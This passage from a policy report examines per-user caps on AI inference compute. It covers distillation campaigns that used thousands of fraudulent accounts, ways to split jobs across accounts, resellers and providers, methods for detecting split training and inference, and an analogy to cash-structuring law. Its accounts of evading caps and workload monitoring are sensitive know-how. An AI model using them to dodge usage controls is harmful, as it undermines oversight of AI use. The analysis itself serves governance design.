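According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, including one that Google said involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

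On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The requests went through the US companies' own services, cloud providers and resellers. The agencies consider distillation the core of the six companies' development work.

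Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail on each company unusually specific, but some of it is inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected material for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The word "core" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the three campaigns, although Anthropic could see only the use of its own models. The evidence that large campaigns took place is much stronger than the evidence that any particular Chinese model owes its abilities to them.

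At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too. The US official said Washington believes that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

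The Chinese reply is fair about the technique, though it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. A compute cap would also apply to distillation done without fraud. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them, with translations, to train an Alibaba model further. If each answer took 20,000 tokens, producing them would have used 100 million tokens, as much as the example job. At the average rate per account in the three campaigns Anthropic reported, eight accounts could have collected the answers.

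A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation also lets a developer reuse a single expensive answer. Once the developer has saved the answers, it can train more models on them without querying the provider again. A cap on the provider's calls would count the compute for each answer only once, however many models the developer trained on it.

### How many accounts a job needs

If a rule gives each account a fixed allowance for each period, such as a day, the number of accounts that a job needs is

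total budget / (allowance per account per period × number of periods),

rounded up to a whole account. For the example job of 100 million tokens, suppose that the cap of a million tokens applies to each account each day. The table gives the number of accounts for different deadlines, first for an ideal split and then with the 25% overhead from the earlier example.

| Time to finish | Accounts, no overhead | Accounts, 25% overhead |
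|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 125 |
| 10 days | 10 | 13 |
| 30 days | 4 | 5 |
| 100 days | 1 | 2 |

A patient user with no overhead needs only one account, because the allowance resets every day. If the allowance were a million tokens a month, the same user would need 100 accounts to finish in a month and nine to finish in a year. The length of the period therefore matters as much as the size of the allowance. The formula also assumes that the job can run in parallel, as distillation can. If each piece has to wait for the one before it, more accounts may not speed up the job.

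A hundred accounts is a small number for a copying campaign. Anthropic found one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each account were allowed a million tokens a day, a network of that size could complete 200 of the example jobs daily. The translation of Bun, which used 6.6 billion tokens not counting text read from the cache, would have used a third of one day's capacity. Closing the accounts has only a limited effect, because these networks replace them, and each new account would bring a new allowance.

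Companies already limit how fast an account can use their models, but those limits are far too high to work as a cap of this size. According to Ansari, in May 2026 Anthropic allowed its lowest tier of customers 30,000 input tokens per minute and its highest standard tier up to 10 million. At those rates, a customer could send 100 million input tokens in 56 hours on the lowest tier and in ten minutes on the highest. Separate limits on output could slow the job.

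To enforce a limit of a million input tokens a day, Anthropic would have to cut the allowance of its lowest tier by a factor of 43. Many ordinary customers would then run out of tokens, because the limit would apply to everything a customer does in a day, not to each task. A help desk that answers 10,000 short questions a day at 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million tokens, though each task is small. If the regulator raised the allowance to 100 million to accommodate busy customers, the example job would fit into one account in one day.

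### Metering, identity and rate limits

Ansari rates twenty methods of governing inference, including the three that a limit on accounts would need. Metering records the tokens used in each call, account identity connects calls to a customer, and rate limits restrict how much a customer can use in a given time. Ansari considers all three deployable now because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already use them. Ansari separately rates how well each method works against users with different levels of ability and resources, because a method that is already in use may not satisfy a regulator.

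| Method | Low-capability user | Medium-capability user | High-capability user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Account identity | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial |

Metering probably keeps its rating against high-capability users, such as intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks, because a customer can't remove calls from the provider's own records. Anthropic could count the exchanges in each copying campaign, for example, but it needed other evidence to work out who was behind the accounts. Metering can therefore be accurate for every account without giving a total for any one person. Rate limits have the same weakness, since they apply to whatever the provider takes to be one customer.

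Metering does much worse when the company running the model is trying to avoid the rule. In that case, Ansari rates it inadequate at low capability, partial at medium and inadequate at high, while account identity and rate limits keep the ratings they have against users. A company that runs models on its own machines doesn't depend on another provider's meter. The American advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and use without an account, among the models that Moonshot copied.

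These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked only seven of the twenty methods, and only for how ready they were to use. Still, the ratings for identity and rate limits agree with what happened in the campaigns, where thousands of accounts got access that Anthropic did not allow.

Anthropic also has a beta feature called task budgets, which Ansari says sets a token ceiling for one task across several turns of a conversation. This is the closest feature to a per-task cap among the services in Ansari's survey. It could limit the tokens used on a job that a customer presents as one task, but it would not by itself link that job to the customer's work in other conversations or accounts.

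### Linking accounts to one user

A provider can try to add up a user's calls by working out which accounts belong together. Anthropic reports linking accounts by shared payment methods, network addresses, coordinated timing and similar requests. It also used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a call. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Other AI companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services and confirmed some of the findings.

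Similar requests reveal model copying only in large numbers. Any office worker could send the prompt that Anthropic gives as a typical example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic saw a pattern only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider that looked at each account separately would have missed the pattern.

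A large job split across accounts to stay under a compute cap might be easier or harder to recognise than distillation, depending on the work. Repeated sampling sends the same question in every call, and a long chain of work passes the same notes from one call to the next, so similar text would appear in many accounts. A software project divided among many agents could look much more varied. Anthropic also knew what to look for in distillation, because copying concentrates on the abilities most valuable for training. A cap would apply to large jobs of any kind, including those with no suspicious content.

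Some warning signs show up in a single account. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and volumes more typical of a large company. They found that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Usage checks should work best on heavily used accounts, such as Moonshot's, and worst where each account makes only a few hundred calls.

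### Wrong links and genuine customers

Anthropic doesn't say how often it links accounts by mistake, but even a low error rate could affect many customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to a copying campaign, and its detection method flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The provider would correctly flag 22,800 accounts and wrongly flag 9,760, so 30% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If it used the same method to look for the example job, which is spread over 100 accounts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Finding a job of that size would therefore require a far more accurate method than finding a campaign like those Anthropic described.

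Comparing accounts in pairs creates a similar problem. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Even if two unrelated accounts match by coincidence only once in a billion comparisons, the provider would get about 500 false matches.

Coincidences are especially likely among people who work or study together. The staff of one office may use the same network and company card, work the same hours and send similar requests. Three hundred students with the same assignment may also send similar requests on the evening before it is due. The provider would be right to connect the office accounts to one employer, but their combined usage could still be misleading. If 200 employees each use 50,000 tokens a day on their own small tasks, the employer's total is 10 million, ten times the example cap.

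The harm to a customer linked by mistake depends on what the provider does next. If the law only requires a report, the customer loses some privacy and may have to answer questions. If the law bans jobs above the cap, the customer could lose access in the middle of legitimate work. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer linked by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

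Linking also requires providers to keep records and look at what customers write. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, Ansari reports, though some customers can get approval for no retention. Google keeps prompts and responses for certain advanced models for 60 days. Billing records may be kept longer, but they can't be used to tell whether two requests were similar. A rule that added up related requests over a year would therefore require these services to keep request logs longer than they do now. In Ansari's view, checking individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unsettled whether existing privacy law permits as much checking as enforcement would need.

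### Resold access

Resellers make it difficult to identify the customer. A reseller buys access from an AI company and passes on requests from its own customers. Some have permission to do this, but the agencies also describe a grey market of unauthorised resellers, known as "transfer stations", that serve users where AI companies don't offer their models. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. Its statement describes reseller networks that mixed requests from copying campaigns with those of unrelated customers.

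Suppose a reseller has 10,000 users who each need 100,000 tokens a day. Together they use a billion tokens, 1,000 times the example cap, though each user is well below it. If the provider counts the reseller as one customer, it blocks all 10,000 users. If it exempts the reseller, one user could run the example job and increase the reseller's traffic that day by only a tenth. Spreading the traffic over 20,000 accounts doesn't help the provider either, because each user's requests may be split across many accounts and mixed with other users' requests.

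An authorised reseller could count each user's tokens and give the provider the totals, or attach a stable code to each user's requests. This would work only if the reseller identified its users properly and reported honestly. An unauthorised reseller has little reason to do either, and even an honest reseller can't see what its users do elsewhere. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

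For a cap to stop a job, the provider also has to link the accounts quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which Anthropic thought gave it an unusually good view of such a campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The example job takes only a day with 100 accounts, so a provider that needed a week to link them could only report the job after it had finished.

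## Detecting split workloads across cloud providers

Even a provider that linked every account correctly would count only the calls to its own service. If a user spreads a job over several companies, someone has to combine their records to find the total. Researchers have proposed methods of doing this for training runs, using records from the cloud companies that rent out the machines. Some of these methods would also work for inference.

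### What cloud companies already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should oversee AI developers through cloud companies, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers tell them and cut off customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the easiest part, because cloud companies already need most of the data to bill customers and run their machines. They know who rented which machines and for how long. They usually also know how much power the machines drew and how much data passed between the machines. They don't normally look at the customer's code or data.

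A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute by multiplying the top speed of the rented chips by the rental time and by the share of that speed the customer probably reached. Readings from the chips themselves give a better estimate. Either estimate is an upper limit for any single task, since the customer may have divided the compute among several. The company can therefore clear any customer whose total is below the cap, because none of that customer's tasks can be above it.

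Heim and colleagues focus on very large customers and exclude services that offer ready-made models, though they think the same methods could help there. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which works out to about 2 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At that speed, one chip could finish the example job of 100 million tokens on gpt-oss-120b in 78 minutes. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training, so the job might take several times longer, but it would still be a very small rental.

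### How the method for training runs works

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn this kind of record keeping into a method for finding training runs that a developer has split to stay below a legal threshold. They call each computing job on rented machines a workload, and they make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can handle the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
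2. These companies can measure each workload's compute, duration and data traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. They can check who their customers are.
4. They can report large workloads, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes around 100 days.

The fourth assumption is the least secure. Cloud companies have the data, but reporting is only partly in place, and countries would have to agree on a common procedure. The fifth makes the task easier because the method only has to slow hidden training, not prevent it. Seferis and Fist count it as a success if a developer would need three years or more to train a model undetected, since other developers will have moved ahead by then.

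A developer could try to hide a training run in several ways. It can train in stages, passing the partly trained model from one account or cloud provider to the next. It can train copies of the model in several places at once and periodically combine their updates. Or it can disguise the workload, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like a service answering customers.

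The first algorithm sorts individual workloads:

1. The customer states what the workload is for. If the answer is training, the cloud company labels it "training".
2. Otherwise, the company measures the total number of operations, the operations per second and the rate at which the machines exchange data.
3. The company compares each measurement with a threshold. If all three reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training", and if none does, it is "non-training".

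If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the algorithm's threshold at 10^24, so that it still detects pieces of a workload as small as a hundredth of the legal limit.

The second algorithm adds up one customer's workloads:

1. For every time interval between the start of the first workload and the end of the last, collect the workloads that the first algorithm flagged.
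2. Add up the compute of those that ran one after another, and divide the sum by the time they took. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the speed reaches a threshold of its own, mark the customer for inspection.
3. Do the same for workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data with each other.
4. Repeat the test for combinations of consecutive and simultaneous workloads.

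Detection depends largely on the speed threshold, which Seferis and Fist would set so low that training a frontier model below it takes three to four years. For 10^26 operations over three years, the threshold is about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 5,000 H100 chips at the speed given above. Suppose a developer splits such a run into ten consecutive workloads of 10^25 operations, each lasting ten days. The total reaches the legal threshold only with the last workload, but the first already exceeds the speed threshold, running at more than 10^19 operations per second, so the cloud company can mark the customer for inspection before the second begins.

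### Weak points in the training method

Seferis and Fist argue for the method using worked examples but did not test it on real cloud records, so its error rate is unknown. Heim and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but those workloads were more uniform than a cloud company's would be. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

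The method is weakest when copies of a model train in several places and exchange little data. Newer training techniques have cut the amount of data they need to exchange by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would stand out, because a normal training run has no reason to send data outside its data centre. They also note that the experiments they reviewed used models of at most a billion parameters on four groups of eight chips.

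Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less confident about detection. They report that start-ups have since trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. One of these runs, INTELLECT-1, combined its updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to make the traffic pattern harder to recognise. They think detection may still be possible from the volume and destination of the traffic, but difficult unless cloud companies share information. They also think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

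These techniques also weaken Seferis and Fist's argument that a disguise can only add activity, so it can never reduce the compute, speed or data exchange that training needs. Their argument holds for a fixed training method, but a developer can switch to one that needs less data exchange.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the pieces of a run barely need to communicate with each other. This is normal in inference, though in training it is still mostly a worry about future techniques.

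### The same signals in split inference

The table compares the thresholds for a 10^26-operation training run with the example job, which is cut into 125 pieces that each carry 200,000 tokens of earlier text. The data threshold assumes a 200-gigabyte model and 100,000 updates, and it is reduced a thousandfold because Seferis and Fist want a wide safety margin.

| Signal | Threshold for training | Example job, finished in one day |
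|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^24 operations | 10^18 operations |
| Speed | 10^18 operations per second | 10^13 operations per second |
| Traffic between machines within a piece | About that of the fastest chip links | None needed if the model fits on one machine |
| Data passed between pieces | 20,000 gigabytes | 0.1 gigabytes |

The job is a million times too small for the first threshold and about 100,000 times too slow for the second. Lowering the thresholds that far would flag a large part of all AI use. Lowering thresholds wouldn't make the data signal useful either, because the text carried between the pieces is only about as large as a few dozen photographs and passes through the user's own computer, not directly between the providers' machines. With repeated sampling, the pieces exchange no data.

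The assumption about customers also fails for inference. Seferis and Fist can tolerate false alarms because so few companies can pay for frontier training that an inspector could visit each one. Millions of people use inference, and the linked-accounts example in the previous section showed how quickly innocent customers outnumber guilty ones in a search that large. Inference users also have no natural deadline. A developer that takes three years to train a model will have been overtaken by competitors, but someone who wants one difficult answer may be able to wait.

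A provider can check every subset of a customer's workloads when there are only a handful of training runs, but 30 workloads have about a billion subsets, and the example job may involve thousands of calls. The provider would have to keep running totals instead.

Running totals over several periods are among the methods that carry over. A user who spreads 100 million tokens evenly over 30 days never reaches a daily limit of 10 million, but reaches a monthly limit of 50 million on the fifteenth day. Customer statements also remain useful, since a company with a busy help desk can explain a high total in advance. Padding the calls with irrelevant text to disguise them adds to the token count. Seferis and Fist make a similar argument about training.

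A cloud provider can use data traffic to work out which simultaneous training workloads belong together, but split inference has no equivalent that the provider could measure from outside. Ansari describes one possible substitute for models that send each token through only part of the network. A provider could log which parts were active and use the pattern to distinguish, for example, programming from factual recall. None of the services Ansari surveyed offers such logs, and the logs would reveal only the kind of work, not whether two calls served the same job. A provider that can't connect the calls has to add up everything a customer does, so the cap applies to each customer instead of each task.

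### Reporting inference that exceeds the training compute

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests a much higher trigger. Cloud companies would watch for inference compute that passes a threshold set above the total compute used to train the model. Unless the user was authorised or a trusted party, the company would report the use to a regulator, who could then investigate its purpose.

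The size of this trigger follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and inference takes about 2N. A model trained on D tokens has therefore used about 6ND operations, and inference catches up after

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

Model size cancels out. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so the trigger would be 45 trillion tokens or more. Later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, would raise the trigger further.

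A user could run the example job 450,000 times before reaching that level. They could repeat the translation of Bun, which used 6.6 billion tokens excluding cached text, about 6,800 times, and those runs would cost more than $1 billion in total at Anthropic's public prices. Almost nobody would need to split a job to avoid such a trigger. Anyone who did could use another 45 trillion tokens at each additional cloud company that counted separately. Even a trigger at a thousandth of the training compute would allow 450 of the example jobs.

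Caputo doesn't specify whose compute use the cloud company should add together, or over what period. If it added up all the customers of a popular model, ordinary use would push the total past the trigger. A hundred million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach it in 45 days. If it counted each customer separately, the trigger might apply to an AI company running an enormous research programme with its own models, but to hardly anyone else.

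Caputo himself worries that reporting would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the authorities would have to learn what the compute was for. He also thinks it might not work, since a user may be able to get dangerous results without using an extraordinary amount of compute. The calculation above strengthens this doubt, because the trigger for reporting is far above the largest projects described in earlier sections. He would consider reporting if the risks from AI rose sharply.

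### Adding up usage at several companies

A low cap loses most of its effect unless it applies to a customer's total use across providers. Suppose ten providers each perfectly enforce a limit of one million tokens per customer per day. A user with an account at each can use 10 million tokens a day and finish the example job in ten days.

To add up a customer's computing use, cloud providers first need a common way to identify the customer. They collect names, addresses, card details and network addresses, but customers can falsify much of this, and the same business may sign up under different subsidiaries. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting under a code instead of a legal name. The code would have to be the same at every provider, so someone would have to issue it after checking the customer's identity. Heim and colleagues recommend adopting the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients,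 including finding out who ultimately owns a company. These checks are reasonable for a few dozen AI developers but would be a heavy burden on people who use AI for everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

The providers also need a common unit. They already meter tokens, but models divide text into tokens differently, and not every provider discloses the parameter count needed to convert tokens into operations.

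Rented machines are harder to include because the cloud company sees chip time but not tokens. On gpt-oss-120b, a million tokens take about 47 seconds of an H100 at the speed used above. If the cloud company reported the most tokens each rental could have produced, almost everyone who rented such a chip for a minute would exceed the cap, though most of them would be doing something else or using the chip far below that speed. Calls through an intermediary could be counted twice. For example, Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and the platform and the model's developer might both report the same call.

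Finally, some organisation has to collect the providers' figures and add them up, including the small ones. If a customer's total over n providers exceeds the cap C, at least one provider must have seen more than C/n, but perhaps none saw much more. Each provider therefore has to report every customer above C/n. The same reasoning led Seferis and Fist to look for pieces a hundredth of the legal size. With a cap of a million tokens and 100 providers, the reporting level would be 10,000 tokens, which a coding agent can use in a single call, so the organisation would end up with a record of nearly every active customer.

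It would also need authority in several countries. Ansari notes that a user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which answers it from a data centre in a third. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could push customers elsewhere, and that exchanging customer data between rivals may conflict with competition law. They think cloud companies could keep most records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect privacy better, but when a job is split across providers, none of them has much reason to suspect a violation.

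### Counting without tracking people

Cryptography can limit a person's total usage without anyone compiling a record of it. An authority could give each verified person 100 digital vouchers a day, each good for 10,000 tokens at any provider. (Cryptographers call these vouchers anonymous tokens.) The authority signs each voucher with a blind signature, which means it doesn't see the serial number. A provider can then confirm that the voucher is genuine, but neither the provider nor the authority can tell whose it is. A shared list of used serial numbers prevents anyone from using a voucher twice. A day's vouchers run out after a million tokens, however many providers the person uses.

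The vouchers would limit usage per person per day, and a help desk would need far more of them than a private user. People could also sell the ones they didn't need. A hundred sellers would be enough for the example job, and because the vouchers are anonymous, no one could see that a single buyer had used them all. The scheme suits a ban better than a reporting duty, since a regulator can't question a user it can't identify.

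Another approach is to do the counting in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into. *STAR* (2026) proposes an anonymous rate limiter built on this hardware. One intended use is to limit how many requests each user makes to AI services that deal with sensitive subjects such as health, without linking the requests to one another. A compute cap would need a version that counts tokens instead of requests, because one request can use a thousand times as many tokens as another.

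Neither approach is ready for an industry-wide count. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that chips with sealed environments were on sale but that nobody had fully tested them for this kind of checking. In 2026, Ansari found that none of the model services surveyed offered inference in such an environment through their ordinary interfaces, and expected the integration to take two to three years.

A provider may also misreport its counts. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way to use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a provider ran a model as stated, without revealing the model's parameters. In its standard mode, a proof reveals little beyond what the customer already receives, including the token counts. In September 2026, two months before *FlashProve-Next*, Ansari estimated that proofs of this kind were five to ten years from routine use, because producing them for the largest models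 takes far too much extra computing. Even perfect proofs that took little computing would only make each provider's figures reliable, and someone would still have to find out which customers were the same person.

### Models that run outside any provider

Providers' records don't cover models that people run on their own machines. Ansari finds no shared point at which anyone could monitor such use, and suggests controls on the chips themselves instead. The example job wouldn't need many chips. A machine ten times slower than the H100 above would finish it in 13 hours if it had enough memory for the model.

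Large private data centres are, in principle, easier to reach. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that own their machines, so a company couldn't avoid them by calling its usage internal. This requires the owner to cooperate or a government to be able to inspect. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods in the survey inadequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware, and the other three only partly effective.

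Decentralised networks are another gap, because they divide the work of running a model among computers owned by many different people, and each participant may see only a fragment of a request. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central coordinator might leave governments with no one to hold responsible or order to stop. When they wrote, no training network was fully decentralised, and developers were still working on fully decentralised inference. They add that running powerful models at scale still takes specialised machines that most people can't afford and that are mostly in large data centres. A cap could therefore still affect someone who needs thousands of the example jobs, even if it missed someone who needs one.

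How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and Ansari describes the gap as closing. Extra compute doesn't always close such a gap. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, cheaper models did not match Claude Opus 5.5 even with four times the budget, although comparing models by price isn't quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones.

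A cap on providers would therefore most affect jobs that only the newest closed models can do. If open models stay some months behind closed ones, a user who can wait that long and has suitable hardware could do the same job with an open model, without anyone counting their usage.

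## Adding up small transactions in cash reporting and cold-medicine sales

American regulators have for decades added up small transactions to catch people who split large ones. Since 1987, banks have had to total the cash that a customer pays in or takes out within a day. Since 2006, federal law has limited how much of a common cold medicine one person may buy in a day and in a month. People can try to stay under either limit by spreading the total over several days, counters or people. The monthly limit on medicine counts purchases made on different days, but the cash rule counts only one day at a time, and splitting cash over a longer period is covered by a separate criminal offence.

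### One business day at one bank

A US bank that handles more than $10,000 in cash for one person in a business day must file a currency transaction report with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports for the police and other agencies. Most of the transactions are legal, and the customer may go ahead with them, so the threshold works like a compute cap that triggers a reporting duty instead of a ban.

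Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. Because people were splitting their deposits, it added the duty to combine transactions 15 years later. The current text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they total more than $10,000 in a day. The bank counts cash in and cash out separately and includes all its domestic branches. If it knows that one person deposited $4,000, $4,000 and $3,000 at three branches on the same day, it must file a report. The same deposits made at three different banks, or at one bank on three different days, do not require one.

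The words "on behalf of" extend the rule to cash deposited by helpers. If three employees each pay $4,000 into their employer's account, the employer's $12,000 total exceeds the threshold even though no single deposit does. Banks therefore have to add up cash both by the person who deposits it and by the person who benefits. An AI provider can usually add up calls only by the account that sent them, because it doesn't know whose orchestrator will use the answers.

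The rule also depends on what the financial institution knows. FinCEN considered a customer who sent cash through two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both, so its records matter more than what each agent saw. In another case, FinCEN looked at three businesses with the same main owner and a shared payroll account. Whether their cash is added together depends on all the circumstances, not on common ownership alone.

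A knowledge condition protects banks from blame for links they could not have seen, but it also gives them less reason to look. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that banks interpreted the duty very differently. One large bank recorded who was at the counter for any transaction of $500 or more, while three others did so only for transactions above $10,000.

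A rule that adds up a day's transactions has to define the day. According to the 2013 edition of the rules from GPO, the government's printing office, banks treat cash deposited at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. Saturday's deposits are therefore added to Monday's. But $9,000 on Monday afternoon and $9,000 on Tuesday morning are never added together, though they are less than a day apart.

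### Splitting on purpose

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. A person can commit it with transactions of any size, at one bank or several, on one day or many, alone or with others, as long as the purpose is to avoid a report. The offence covers transactions that the daily count misses, because the total doesn't have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The money doesn't have to come from crime either.

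It can be hard to prove that someone split up a transaction to avoid a reporting rule. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a casino in Reno with $100,000 in cash to pay part of a gambling debt. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of that size, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the majority read this as requiring proof that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid reporting.

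Congress removed that requirement for structuring later the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and split the money to avoid it, but not that they knew splitting was a crime. The change made it easier to convict people, including those who had committed no other crime. Tax investigators also seized money that small businesses had earned legally. In 2019, Congress barred the tax agency from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

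Much of the evidence of structuring comes from banks, which must file a suspicious-activity report when a customer appears to be splitting transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. GAO counted more than 900,000 instances of structuring in these reports in each year from 2019 to 2023. Some of the customers are probably harmless. Bank staff described people who became uncomfortable when asked for personal details and then cancelled a large transaction or split it into smaller ones, though splitting it can be a federal crime.

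An intent test would be harder to apply to compute than to cash. People seldom have a good reason to split a $30,000 deposit among four branches, so doing so is evidence of intent to evade the reporting rule. AI developers often split work for reasons unrelated to any cap. The team that wrote a compiler with Claude used about 1.1 million tokens per session when no cap existed. Thousands of calls just under a million tokens would therefore be weak evidence of intent, unless the calls had been longer before the cap took effect or the orchestrator's settings referred to it. The test would still be useful against users who left such evidence, and it would spare developers who had always worked in small pieces.

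### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year, 62% more than in 2002. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, because the $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972, when it was worth about $73,000 in 2023 dollars.

Law enforcement agencies open very few of the reports. From 2014 to 2023, they used FinCEN's own system to open 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed in those years. Counting agencies' internal systems as well, GAO found that they opened less than 3% of those reports in 2023. These figures are imperfect measures of use, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or download thousands of reports and read none. Even so, most reports almost certainly go unused.

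The agencies still want the reports, and 91% of them told GAO in a survey that the reports were important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly use them as a searchable database, looking up a suspect's name to find bank accounts they didn't know about, and nobody can tell in advance which reports will be useful. The tax agency's criminal investigation arm started only about 35 cases a year from them. Officials also argued that the duty to report is useful even when nobody reads the reports, because criminals who try to avoid being reported tend to behave in ways that banks notice. That is plausible, but 90% of agencies also said they could have used suspicious-activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient.

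FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40, or $71 million for all those filed in 2023. Some banks put the cost between $10 and $81 per report, which would bring the total to as much as $1.7 billion. Part of the work is combining transactions, and the resulting reports can be of little use to investigators. One bank had seen reports that named more than 750 people and businesses. Officials complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to follow.

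Raising the cash reporting threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports filed by banks and other institutions in 2023 by 65%, because most reportable transactions are only a little above $10,000. AI jobs may be similar, with many moderately large jobs for each very large one. If so, a regulator that sets a reporting threshold slightly too low could receive several times as many reports as it can use.

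Banks can also exempt some customers, including other banks, government bodies and certain businesses that regularly handle cash. This makes sense for a grocery shop that deposits its takings every day. But large banks use few exemptions, because documenting one costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. Reports on food shops, restaurants and petrol stations remain among the most common, and investigators open them less often than average.

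Pressure to raise the threshold increased in 2026. *H.R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In June, lawmakers also asked FinCEN for higher thresholds in a letter that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised. According to the letter, all duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, including cash reporting, cost $59 billion a year. In July, FinCEN's director said that Treasury's leaders were discussing the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that they were still considering an increase in mid-September and might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

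FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for certain money services businesses (a category that includes firms that cash cheques or send money abroad) in Texas and New Mexico. They must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, according to Blankenship (2026) in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. An earlier border order started at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. A low threshold for a few businesses near the border forces someone splitting transactions there to make many more of them to avoid a report, without requiring more reports from every bank in the country.

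### What banks could see together

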